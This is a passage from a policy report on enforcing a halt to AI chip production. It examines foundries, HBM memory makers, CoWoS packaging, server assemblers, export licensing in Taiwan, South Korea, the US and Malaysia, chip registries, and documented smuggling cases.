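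- Die area fails in both directions. The gaming GPU in Nvidia's RTX 5090 measures about 750 square millimetres, nearly as large as an H100. AMD's MI300X, an AI chip, divides its arithmetic among eight dies of about 115 square millimetres each, similar in size to a phone processor.
- Performance is a better measure, but the foundry needs the designer to supply or confirm the figure.

Checking for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a useful second way to tell training chips from phone chips, because almost every leading training chip has it and phones don't. The foundry may not know what memory will go beside a die, but the packaging plant will.

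The November rule is an early sign of how much a broad definition can disrupt. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC held several shipments for both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviewed them. A source told Nikkei Asia that the rule affected phone processors and chips for self-driving cars. The Vanguard USA notes that TSMC has not confirmed the pause, and nobody has said how many shipments it involved. The problem may ease once designers file their paperwork. A halt that relied on the same presumption would cause similar delays, mostly affecting small companies without approved status.

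BIS has also begun to regulate how foundries divide their capacity. According to BIS, an exporter selling H200s to China under the January 2026 policy must certify that making them will not divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced products for American users. This condition protects American AI developers, but a government that wanted to slow them could instead reserve foundry capacity for other products.

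### Inspecting the factories

Supporters of an international halt sometimes claim that inspectors would have to watch fewer than 20 factories. The table above lists 13 sites, counting each named location once. A few Chinese sites would bring the total to between 15 and 20, so the claim is roughly right for sites that work at 7 nanometres or finer. The claim is wrong if each building is counted separately, because TSMC's Tainan site alone contains several large factories.

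The total also depends on how old a process inspectors worry about. If they used the US threshold of 16 nanometres, they would have to add plants owned by UMC in Taiwan and GlobalFoundries in New York State, along with more of TSMC's, Samsung's, Intel's and SMIC's. Older plants can make useful AI chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, a 12-nanometre chip. A V100 has a TPP of about 2,000, so matching one H100 would take roughly eight of them and much more electricity. Inspectors could reasonably start with the newest plants, but they would soon have to cover the older ones too.

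A complete shutdown would be easy to verify because an advanced factory uses a great deal of electricity, with each EUV machine drawing about a megawatt. ASML's online monitoring would provide another check. Halting only AI dies would require inspectors inside the building to lock away the masks for banned designs and compare the factory's records with the wafers that leave. Locking away masks is attractive because they are few, physical and specific to a design, and making a new set takes weeks. But inspectors would also need to check that a supposedly new phone chip was not a banned design under another name. To do that, they would have to see layouts that TSMC's customers guard closely, and those customers would want strong assurances about who employed the inspectors.

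### Taiwan's powers and interests

Taiwan can control the same exports without American help. Its Foreign Trade Act requires permits to export strategic high-tech commodities, and in June 2025 the government added Huawei and SMIC to the list of organisations that exporters need a permit to supply. In September 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of Taiwan's office there, then suspended the measure two days later. So the government is willing to use chip exports as leverage, at least against a small customer.

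These powers only allow Taiwan to halt deliveries. To stop production directly, it would probably need a new law or a presidential emergency order, which the legislature would have to confirm within ten days. The state owns about 6% of TSMC, which gives it influence but not control.

Taiwan's government would have strong reasons to resist a halt. TSMC says AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025, and AI exports helped the Taiwanese economy grow by more than 8% that year. Many Taiwanese also think the world's dependence on their factories deters a Chinese attack and gives the United States a reason to help defend them. Officials have said TSMC's overseas plants should stay two generations behind its best ones at home, partly to preserve that dependence. A halt that applied only to AI dies would threaten that dependence less than a plan to move the factories abroad,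 but the government would want to know who would compensate Taiwan and whether Samsung and Intel had to stop too.

The United States would have a lot of influence over the answer, because TSMC depends on American machines and software and Taiwan depends on American weapons. TSMC has followed each major American restriction on its Chinese customers since 2020, though none of them cost it anything close to its whole AI business.

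Bringing Taiwan into a treaty would also be difficult, because it is not a member of the United Nations and China objects to its joining agreements between states. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under arrangements that involve the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency. A similar arrangement could let inspectors into the factories in Tainan without requiring Beijing to recognise Taiwan as a state.

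## Memory makers and packaging plants

A finished logic die still has to be packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Unlike the foundries' work, HBM production and this packaging serve AI almost exclusively, so an order to stop them would halt the production of AI chips without affecting most of the electronics industry.

### How HBM is stacked

HBM consists of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which stores each bit as a charge on a capacitor. The maker etches thousands of vertical holes through each DRAM die and fills them with copper to carry signals up and down. It grinds the wafers to about 50 micrometres, thinner than a sheet of paper, and cuts out the dies. Then it stacks 8, 12 or 16 of them on a base die that routes data in and out, bonds the layers through tiny metal bumps, and fills the gaps with resin.

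One bad layer can ruin an HBM stack. If each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of bonding without a fault, about 89% of stacks (0.99^12) will work. These faults and the space that the vertical connections take up make HBM expensive to produce. Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM.

The memory is fast because it has so many connections:

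bytes a second = data connections × bits a second on each ÷ 8

A standard server memory module has 64 data connections and delivers about 51 gigabytes a second, at 6.4 billion bits a second on each connection. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, has 2,048 connections. At 8 billion bits a second on each, it delivers 2,048 gigabytes a second, about 40 times as much as the module. A circuit board has no room for that many wires, so the stacks and the logic die have to sit within millimetres of each other on a base with much finer wiring.

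### Why a training chip needs it

An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while its memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second. To be fully used, the chip has to perform about 295 operations on each byte it fetches. The large matrix multiplications in training can reuse numbers that often, but other steps, such as updating the model's parameters, use each number only a few times. With 12 ordinary server modules instead of HBM, the chip would need about 1,600 operations per byte and would spend much of a training run waiting for data.

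Answering users depends on memory even more. When serving a single user, the chip has to reread the model's parameters for each piece of the reply. Reading a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters takes an H100 about 21 milliseconds, and would take 114 milliseconds with the server modules.

Some chips do not use HBM. The RTX 5090 gaming GPU uses graphics memory that is a little over half as fast as the H100's. It has only 32 gigabytes, compared with 288 on the B300, a recent Blackwell chip. A developer would have to split a large model across many more gaming GPUs, which lack fast direct links to each other. Cerebras, a Californian company, puts memory on processors the size of a wafer and has trained models on them. A developer without HBM could therefore still train large models, but more slowly and at much greater cost.

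### SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron

SK Hynix is still the largest HBM maker, but Samsung has been catching up. The research firm Counterpoint estimates each company's share of HBM revenue, as reported by 서, in *삼성전자, HBM 점유율 33%로 '껑충'…SK하이닉스와 격차 좁혔다*:

| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
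| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

Samsung told investors in July that its share of the HBM market could approach its share of the whole DRAM market in the second half of the year, according to The Tribune's *Samsung narrows SK hynix HBM lead as HBM4 shipments accelerate*. Samsung had 38% of the DRAM market in the third quarter (The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026)), so this would mean a further rise in its HBM share.

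The three companies have different customers. The Korea Times' *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung* (2026) collects analysts' estimates that Nvidia will take about 65% of SK Hynix's HBM shipments in 2027 but only 35% of Samsung's. The rest of Samsung's would go to Google, Amazon, AMD and others. If SK Hynix alone stopped, Nvidia would suffer most, because it was due to get 54% of its HBM from SK Hynix this year.

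Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are all moving from HBM3E to HBM4, which Nvidia uses in Vera Rubin. HBM4 was delayed in the second quarter, according to 헤럴드경제's *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). By the third quarter it brought in about 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue, and SK Hynix expected it to overtake HBM3E in the fourth, according to 이's *삼성·SK하이닉스, HBM 가격 협상력 확인…AMD "인상분 고객과 나눠 부담*. Micron said in June that it had shipped more than $1 billion of HBM4.

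HBM4 also makes SK Hynix dependent on TSMC, which supplies its base dies. Memory makers used to produce base dies themselves. Micron still does, and Samsung gets its HBM4 base dies from its own foundry. If a government ordered TSMC to stop making HBM base dies, SK Hynix would have only its existing stock.

### CoWoS and final testing

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", and the work goes roughly in that order:

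1. TSMC makes the interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring that will connect the logic dies to the memory. Older versions use one piece of silicon. Blackwell's interposer is so large that TSMC instead sets small silicon bridges into a layer of resin.
2. It places tested logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a wafer of interposers and solders them down through thousands of microscopic bumps.
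3. It fills the gaps with resin, grinds the surface flat and cuts the wafer into modules.
4. It mounts each module on a substrate, a small circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart for a server board, and adds a lid.
5. A testing company feeds signals through the finished package, runs it hot to expose early failures, and sorts the chips by speed and by how many of their units work.

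By the usual industry estimates, a wafer fits 29 H100 packages but only about 16 of the larger Blackwell ones. TSMC therefore has to expand its packaging capacity substantially just to keep shipping the same number of chips.

A fault at this stage is expensive because one bad connection can spoil a whole package, which for Blackwell means two logic dies and eight memory stacks. Testing a Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long as testing a Hopper chip, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. King Yuan Electronics, a Taiwanese contractor, does much of this testing for Nvidia.

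The people who run a packaging plant know more about an AI chip than anyone earlier in the supply chain. They know which logic dies go into it, how much memory it has, and exactly how many working packages the plant ships. A government that wanted a register of every new AI chip could start it at the packaging plants, although the people who run them don't know who will use each chip.

### ASE, Amkor and Intel

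The research firm DIGITIMES forecasts 26 million high-end AI chips for 2027 and expects TSMC to package 85.8% of them, according to udn's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. That leaves about 3.7 million for other companies. The main packaging contractors are Amkor of the United States and ASE of Taiwan, which also owns the large packaging firm SPIL. DIGITIMES expects demand for their versions of CoWoS to reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as much as in 2026. Most of the growth comes from server processors that TSMC has no room for.

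Intel's different method, EMIB, puts small silicon bridges inside the substrate, so the package doesn't need an interposer. Amazon plans to use EMIB for some of its Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to use it for a future TPU in 2028.

If TSMC alone stopped packaging, chip designers would try to send their work to these three companies, but they would first have to redesign and retest each package, and they would find little spare capacity. DIGITIMES expects ASE to be able to process 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and Amkor 20,000, while TSMC is aiming for 227,000. An order to TSMC alone might therefore be enough for a few months, but a longer halt would have to include ASE, Amkor and Intel.

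### Why a stop here would affect little besides AI

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM, by value, and over 90% of its CoWoS capacity, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Much of the rest of the HBM and CoWoS capacity also went into AI chips, designed by smaller or Chinese companies, so an order to stop making HBM would affect almost nothing except AI.

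Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure for the four designers' share of packaging, roughly 80–85% after TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity during 2025. The two figures are compatible because they cover different periods. The four took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then almost doubled its capacity, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, which left more for other customers.

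If the four designers took all packaging capacity in the first half of 2025 and 82.5% in the second, and capacity grew steadily between the midpoints of those ranges, their share for the whole year would be about 90%. Epoch AI's method raises the annual figure a little further because it counts packaging about eight weeks before each chip shipped, which brings in some of the weeks of 2024 when capacity was tightest, and adds the unfinished and unsold chips that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. For judging a halt today, a packaging share of 80–85% is the better starting point. The four designers' share of HBM rose instead, and by late 2025 they were taking nearly all of it.

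Packaging is also becoming less specific to AI. AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, both server processors, will use CoWoS or something similar in 2027. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects AMD's use of CoWoS to grow as a result and Nvidia's share to fall (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). Some of these processors will go into AI servers, but many will do ordinary computing. A government could exempt both processors by banning only packages that contain HBM, since neither has any.

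Stopping HBM production could help other buyers of memory, because the same factories make ordinary DRAM. That DRAM is so scarce that in the first nine months of 2026, Samsung's memory chips sold for about 3.7 times the previous year's average price. By Micron's ratio, each gigabyte of HBM not made would free enough capacity for about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, though converting the production lines would take time.

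A packaging halt would also stop shipments sooner than a foundry halt. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. If TSMC began no new packages, shipments would stop in roughly two months, compared with four if it began no new dies. Finished dies would accumulate unless the foundry stopped too, and TSMC could package them once the halt ended. A halt to HBM alone would probably take longer to affect shipments, because Nvidia and other designers keep some memory in stock.

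### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

Packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. As TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, memory became the limit. American designers were moving to chips with much more memory, such as the B300, which has more than twice as much as the H200. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from half at the start of 2024.

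Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025 (about $53 billion in its dataset). HBM accounted for around $20 billion of the increase. HBM was so scarce that some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

In May, Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. Later reports support this. Samsung said in October that it had sold all the HBM it would make in 2027, and SK Hynix had agreed prices and quantities with its main customers. SK Hynix is also ordering more equipment to package and test HBM4, and plans to start using the equipment in the first half of 2027 (권, 2026, *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다*). Micron expects a new packaging plant in Singapore to add HBM capacity in the same period, and has brought forward the first shipments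 from a new Taiwanese factory to mid-2027 (김, 2026, *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*).

Packaging is also scarce again. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and it was still short in September, along with TSMC's 3- and 2-nanometre wafers (Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Industry estimates cited by Tom's Hardware put TSMC's capacity at over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026. If that and the 227,000 target are both year-end figures, capacity will average about 167,000 in 2027, below the 180,000 that DIGITIMES expects customers to need. TSMC may also reach its target late, because packaging equipment takes seven to nine months or more to arrive, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least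 200K wafers in 2027*.

Investors are less sure that demand will last. Samsung's and SK Hynix's shares have fallen to about half their peaks, partly because of worries about Nvidia after Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive on 12 November. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits* points out that both companies' contracts allow changes to quantities and delivery dates. But Nvidia has raised its sales forecast since Huang left.

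While the shortage lasts, an order restricting any one of the three memory makers would reduce the world's output of AI chips, because the other two have almost nothing spare to sell. That would change if demand fell or the new factories made enough to meet it.

### The rush before the December 2024 controls

The United States has already tried to cut off China's supply of HBM. On 2 December 2024 BIS announced that companies would need a licence to send HBM to China, including HBM made abroad with American technology. The rule covers stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included every type then in production. Companies had until 31 December to comply.

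Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December. That was nearly as much as the world spent on HBM in an average month of 2024, about $1.5 billion, based on Micron's estimate of $18 billion for the year. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 7 million would be enough for about 875,000 of these chips.

Such a large shipment is hard to explain except as stockpiling. Reuters had reported in August that Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected controls. The four weeks between the announcement and the deadline gave them a last chance to buy. Exports to China collapsed after the deadline, so the rule worked, but the buyers already had memory for a large number of chips.

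A country that announced a general halt to HBM in advance would probably cause a similar rush, this time by American designers. They might get less, because all three makers are now effectively sold out, whereas in 2024 Samsung was struggling to sell its newer HBM to Nvidia and had memory to spare. Designers could still take early delivery of existing stock and package it before the deadline, so an order that took effect the day it was announced would work much better.

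The 2024 rule's HBM controls generally did not cover memory already packaged with a processor. SemiAnalysis alleged in 2025 that a packaging contractor had used weak solder to join HBM to cheap logic dies, so that buyers in China could remove the memory and use it elsewhere. A packaging engineer would have good reason to question such a design, and a future rule could require contractors to report it.

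### Which governments could order a stop

| Company | Work | Headquarters | Main sites for this work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | HBM | South Korea | South Korea |
| Samsung | HBM | South Korea | South Korea |
| Micron | HBM | United States | Taiwan and Japan, with Singapore to follow |
| TSMC | CoWoS | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| ASE | Packaging and testing | Taiwan | Taiwan, Malaysia |
| Amkor | Packaging and testing | United States | South Korea, with a plant under construction in Arizona |
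| Intel | EMIB packaging | United States | United States, Malaysia |

Taiwan could halt most of the world's AI chip packaging by ordering TSMC and ASE to stop, though the order would face the same legal limits and pressures as one to the foundries. The United States could pressure all the packaging companies, because its rules on approved and authorised chip designers bind them as well as the foundries, as Holland & Knight note.

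South Korea's government is the most important for memory because the country's two HBM makers earned about 83% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If both stopped production, Micron could supply less than a fifth of the current market, and AI chip output would fall roughly in proportion once chip designers had used up their stocks of HBM.

The Korean government already requires licences to export goods that could be useful for weapons. It tightened these rules on 1 September 2026 and added advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to its control lists, according to Yulchon's *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026). Exporters of controlled goods must check who the buyer and end user are before they apply for a licence. If they later have reason to think the deal no longer matches the licence, they must suspend the shipment and consult the authorities.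 The trade ministry made these changes by amending a public notice, so it could probably add more kinds of memory the same way.

Korean licensing can already slow trade considerably. Oral (2026) reports in *Çip ihracatında izin krizi* that some permits for chip equipment that used to take a few days now take more than two months. But a rule about weapons is an awkward basis for refusing to supply Nvidia, one of the Korean memory industry's best customers. An international treaty would give the government a firmer basis, because Korean trade law also allows it to restrict exports to meet international obligations on peace and security. The government would probably need a new law to stop production inside South Korea, not just exports.

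The United States could act even if South Korea didn't. The 2024 rule already applies to HBM made in South Korea, and BIS could try to extend it to memory bound for TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan. The United States also has leverage over both South Korean memory makers because their large factories in China need US permission to bring in equipment. In 2025 BIS replaced the factories' standing permission with annual approval.

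This pressure has limits because the United States needs Korean memory for its AI industry and wants Korean companies to build factories in America. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, describes resistance to one such project, a possible $45 billion investment by SK Hynix in New York.

### What South Korea would lose

South Korea exported $56.4 billion of chips in October 2026, almost half of its exports that month and nearly 260% more than a year earlier (The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026)). The Bank of Korea has warned that this leaves the economy exposed to changes in American spending on AI. South Korea's government would therefore have more to lose from a halt than most others.

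HBM is only part of this trade, however. SK Hynix's largest customer, presumably Nvidia, accounted for 14.8% of its sales in the first nine months of 2026. One estimate suggests that Nvidia takes 65% of SK Hynix's HBM. If Nvidia bought nothing else from the company, HBM would make up about 23% of SK Hynix's sales. The true figure may differ because Nvidia also buys other kinds of memory and doesn't pay the same prices as other customers.

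SK Hynix could also replace some of the lost sales with ordinary DRAM. It told investors in October that rising HBM prices would narrow the profitability gap between the two in 2027, which implies that ordinary DRAM was more profitable. At those prices, a halt that covered only HBM might cost the company little.

But DRAM prices are high largely because AI data centres also need so much ordinary memory. If companies stopped building data centres because they could no longer get AI chips, the price would fall just as the factories switched to making more DRAM. In early November analysts expected Samsung and SK Hynix to make a combined operating profit of about 965 trillion won ($720 billion) in 2027. Much of that depends on the AI boom continuing, so South Korea would probably want compensation for a halt as well as a guarantee that Micron would stop at the same time.

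## Server makers, distributors and customs authorities

Dozens of companies build packaged chips into working racks and deliver them to data centres, so this stage is a poor place to halt production. Halting deliveries, however, would depend on these companies, because they decide where chips go and keep the records. Governments already rely on the companies' checks to enforce export licences, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded those checks.

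### From a package to a working rack

In Nvidia's GB200 system, an assembler mounts two Blackwell GPUs and a Grace processor on one board. It puts two of these boards in a tray, with network cards and metal plates that carry cooling liquid over the chips. A rack holds 18 of these trays, with 72 GPUs in total, and nine trays of switches that pass data between the GPUs. More than 5,000 copper cables connect the trays at the back. The finished rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and sells for roughly $3 million.

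The assembler then fills the cooling system, checks for leaks and runs the rack at full load to find faulty parts. The GPUs in 100 racks draw about 7 megawatts, so an assembler that wants to test more racks at once may have to wait for a bigger grid connection. At the data centre, technicians link the racks with optical cables and more switches, which the racks need to train a large model together. Many of these switches come from Nvidia or use Broadcom's chips.

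| Company | Headquarters | Main sites for AI servers | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | Taiwan | Taiwan, Mexico, Texas | Nvidia, large cloud companies |
| Quanta | Taiwan | Taiwan, California, Tennessee, Thailand | Large cloud companies |
| Wistron, with its subsidiary Wiwynn | Taiwan | Taiwan, Mexico, Malaysia, Texas | Nvidia, Dell, large cloud companies |
| Dell | United States | Mostly contract makers' plants | Smaller cloud companies, businesses, governments |
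| Supermicro | United States | California, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Malaysia | Smaller cloud companies, businesses |

Foxconn is the largest AI server maker and claims about 40% of the market. Its rivals build racks to the same Nvidia designs, so customers could move their purchases to them within months if Foxconn stopped. An order to halt assembly would have to cover Foxconn, these rivals and their smaller competitors. Stopping the chip packaging plants would have the same effect with fewer orders, because the assemblers would soon run out of chips.

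Some servers go directly from the manufacturer to the user, while others are resold several times. Quanta can ship a rack straight to a Google data centre. A small cloud company in Asia may buy from a local reseller, who bought from a distributor, who bought from Dell or Supermicro. Most of the known smuggling cases involve these longer routes.

### Serial numbers and delivery records

Every data-centre GPU has a serial number, and so do the board, the server and the rack. Assemblers record which GPU went into which server because they need to trace faults and honour warranties. Their records are the best source for a chip registry, a government list of where each AI chip is and who owns it, but others would have to supply the rest:

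| Event | Who records it | What a registry would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging and testing | TSMC and packaging contractors | How many working chips of each model exist |
| Assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and others | Which server contains each chip |
| Sale and shipment | Server brands, distributors, freight companies | Buyer, delivery address and date |
| Border crossing | Customs authorities | Declared goods, sender and recipient |
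| Installation | Data-centre owner | Which chips are running at the site |
| Repair and disposal | Designer, server brand, recycler | Which chips have left service |

Suppose packaging plants report a million chips of one model, data centres register 940,000, and assemblers and distributors hold another 55,000. The registry would then show that 5,000 were missing. With serial numbers, officials could also find the last company that signed for each missing chip and ask it to explain.

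Customs records would add limited information. The main international customs code for computers, 8471, covers both AI servers and office PCs. The United States requires exporters to file details electronically when goods leave the country, including the control classification and any licence number, but a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia produces no US filing. No government has yet combined all these records.

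### How a sale abroad is licensed

Suppose Dell sells a Thai cloud company some Blackwell servers that a contractor assembled in Taiwan. Nvidia supplies the chip's export classification, and Dell uses it to classify the server. Dell must then find out where the servers are going, who will own and use them, and where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. If the answers mean Dell needs a licence, it applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. A licence covers named parties and a stated quantity, and usually has conditions. Dell must keep its records for five years.

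Some licence requirements depend on where the buyer's parent company is based rather than where the goods are sent. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that since November 2023 sellers have needed a licence to supply these items to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, even if the company itself is located elsewhere. BIS says the requirement also covers indirect purchases by such companies. According to Holland & Knight, the agency maintains that the requirement always had this meaning and advises companies that broke it to report themselves. Sellers who checked only the name on the delivery papers may have broken it.

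Nvidia is responsible for classifying its products and for its own sales, and each assembler or distributor for its own exports and transfers. A freight company breaks the law if it knowingly carries an illegal shipment. The buyer needs permission to resell the servers or move them somewhere that requires a licence. BIS can fine a company for an innocent mistake, but prosecutors must prove that a defendant broke the law wilfully.

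The November 2026 rule puts more of the burden on sellers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier must obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't provide it, BIS will presume the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A supplier that ships without a licence must also tell the recipient in writing that some later changes of use require one.

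This is an improvement because sellers can no longer protect themselves by asking few questions. But they still rely largely on buyers' documents, which smugglers will falsify.

### Why a foreign-made server stays under US rules

Under the de minimis rule, US export law normally covers a foreign-made product only if controlled American parts exceed 25% of its value for most destinations, or 10% for a few. GPUs account for most of the price of an AI rack, so many racks would exceed the limit. A seller might still try to get under it by treating the GPUs as a small part of a larger system.

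The foreign direct product rule still covers an advanced chip, such as a Blackwell GPU, after Foxconn installs it in a server in Mexico. The practical reason is that the chip does the same work in the server as it did on the board, and someone can take it out again. Katten adds that the November rule bars suppliers from relying on the de minimis rule if they know that anyone in the supply chain intends a prohibited use.

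The United States can't easily arrest a distributor in Kuala Lumpur or search its warehouse, but it can put the distributor on the Entity List or threaten the American company that sold it the servers. These measures work well against a firm that hopes to sell Nvidia servers for years, but poorly against a shell company set up for a single deal.

### The five countries added in November 2026

The November rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, and servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It also covers transfers within those countries, so a Malaysian company needs a licence to sell these chips to another company in Malaysia. BIS will decide each application individually. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that officials will consider US security interests, the destination country's export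 controls and how well that country cooperates with BIS on enforcement.

Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement. Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company needs one to do the same. A Taiwanese assembler with a plant in Thailand may still receive chips for its production lines, because the rule keeps a licence exception for manufacturing.

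The exemption applies only if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report. The report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any further end users, and give the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The National Law Review's list of required details doesn't include serial numbers. BIS will know that a company sent 5,000 GPUs of a given model to a site, but an inspector who finds 5,000 there can't tell from the report whether they are the same ones. Adding serial numbers would take exporters little effort, since the assemblers already record them.

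Each report is due on the first business day of the following month, so BIS may not learn of a delivery on 1 December 2026 until 4 January 2027, almost five weeks later. That is soon enough to notice a suspicious pattern of sales but probably too late to stop a shipment.

The commerce secretary can add more countries. BIS also warns that governments tolerating evasion may face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the export control system. Such a threat may be more effective than another check on individual sellers, because it gives the governments of transit countries a reason to investigate companies on their own territory.

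### Is the United Arab Emirates a sixth?

The licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) isn't new, although Holland & Knight list the UAE with the five countries as having a new one.

Until July 2026 the UAE belonged to a group of countries to which exports of these chips already needed a licence. That month BIS moved it into a more favoured group, but the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips, with an exemption for certain approved buyers. The November rule kept the requirement when it rewrote the list of destinations, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms. The count of five is therefore correct for new destinations.

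The UAE also gets easier terms. Officials presume they will approve its applications, according to A&O Shearman. Emirati government agencies need no licence, though this exemption doesn't cover government-owned companies. BIS has also approved two AI companies based there and a list of American AI companies and their subsidiaries. The two Emirati companies have until 6 April 2027 to become American companies, or they must apply to keep their status.

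### Malaysia's permits and disclosure plans

Malaysia itself began regulating the trade before the United States added the country to the list. Since 14 July 2025 it has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country, as Mondaq's *Post-Recission* describes. It used an existing law on strategic goods to do this, while Washington was reportedly drafting chip restrictions aimed at Malaysia and Thailand.

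Malaysia's permit covers chips leaving the country. In November 2026 the trade minister said data centres would also have to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much power they use, according to The Vanguard USA. The import figures would be useful because subtracting permitted exports from them gives the number of chips that should still be in the country.

Power use provides a rough check on that number. When busy, 10,000 Blackwell GPUs draw around 10 megawatts. If an owner declared 10,000 GPUs but the data centre never drew more than 2 megawatts, officials would have reason to inspect it. The low reading wouldn't prove the declaration false, because the GPUs might be idle or still in their boxes. Officials would also need power readings from the electricity supplier, since an owner could misreport power use as well as chips.

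### What the AI Overwatch Act would do

Representative Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, soon after President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The bill, which borrows from the law on arms sales, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China or another country of concern. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution.

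Congress would find it hard to use that power against a sale the president wanted, because he can veto a joint resolution and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never blocked one with it.

The ban on Blackwell-class chips in the version cleared for the defence bill is stronger. It would change little at first, because BIS already refuses these licences for China by default, but no administration could relax it without Congress. A ban limited to Blackwell-class chips would not change H200 licensing. In early December it was unclear whether the merged bill would also keep the congressional review, which could cover H200 sales.

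Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought Trump would have to sign almost anything attached to the defence bill because he wants the military spending in it.

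### How many chips have smugglers moved?

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China. It put the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence consists of court cases, press investigations and sellers' claims.

The Financial Times found evidence in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If each GPU and its share of the server cost about $40,000, that is 25,000 GPUs, or 100,000 a year at the same pace. This is close to the think tank's median, but the two estimates rest on similar kinds of evidence, so their agreement adds only a little confidence.

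By November 2026 American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into the diversion of AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, and some defendants have admitted their part. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, a position that is no longer defensible. The table includes some of the larger American cases and one from Singapore.

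| Case | Status | Value | Whose check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, a Texas company | Company and owner pleaded guilty in 2025 | At least $160 million, exported or attempted | Suppliers' check on the buyer |
| Supermicro servers sold to a South-East Asian company | Three people charged in March 2026, including a Supermicro co-founder | About $2.5 billion in sales, part of it allegedly diverted | Allegedly Supermicro's compliance checks |
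| Dell and Supermicro servers sold through Singapore | Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 | About $390 million | Allegedly the server makers' checks on end users |
| A Californian man | Arrested in November 2026 | More than $300 million, allegedly | Not yet clear |

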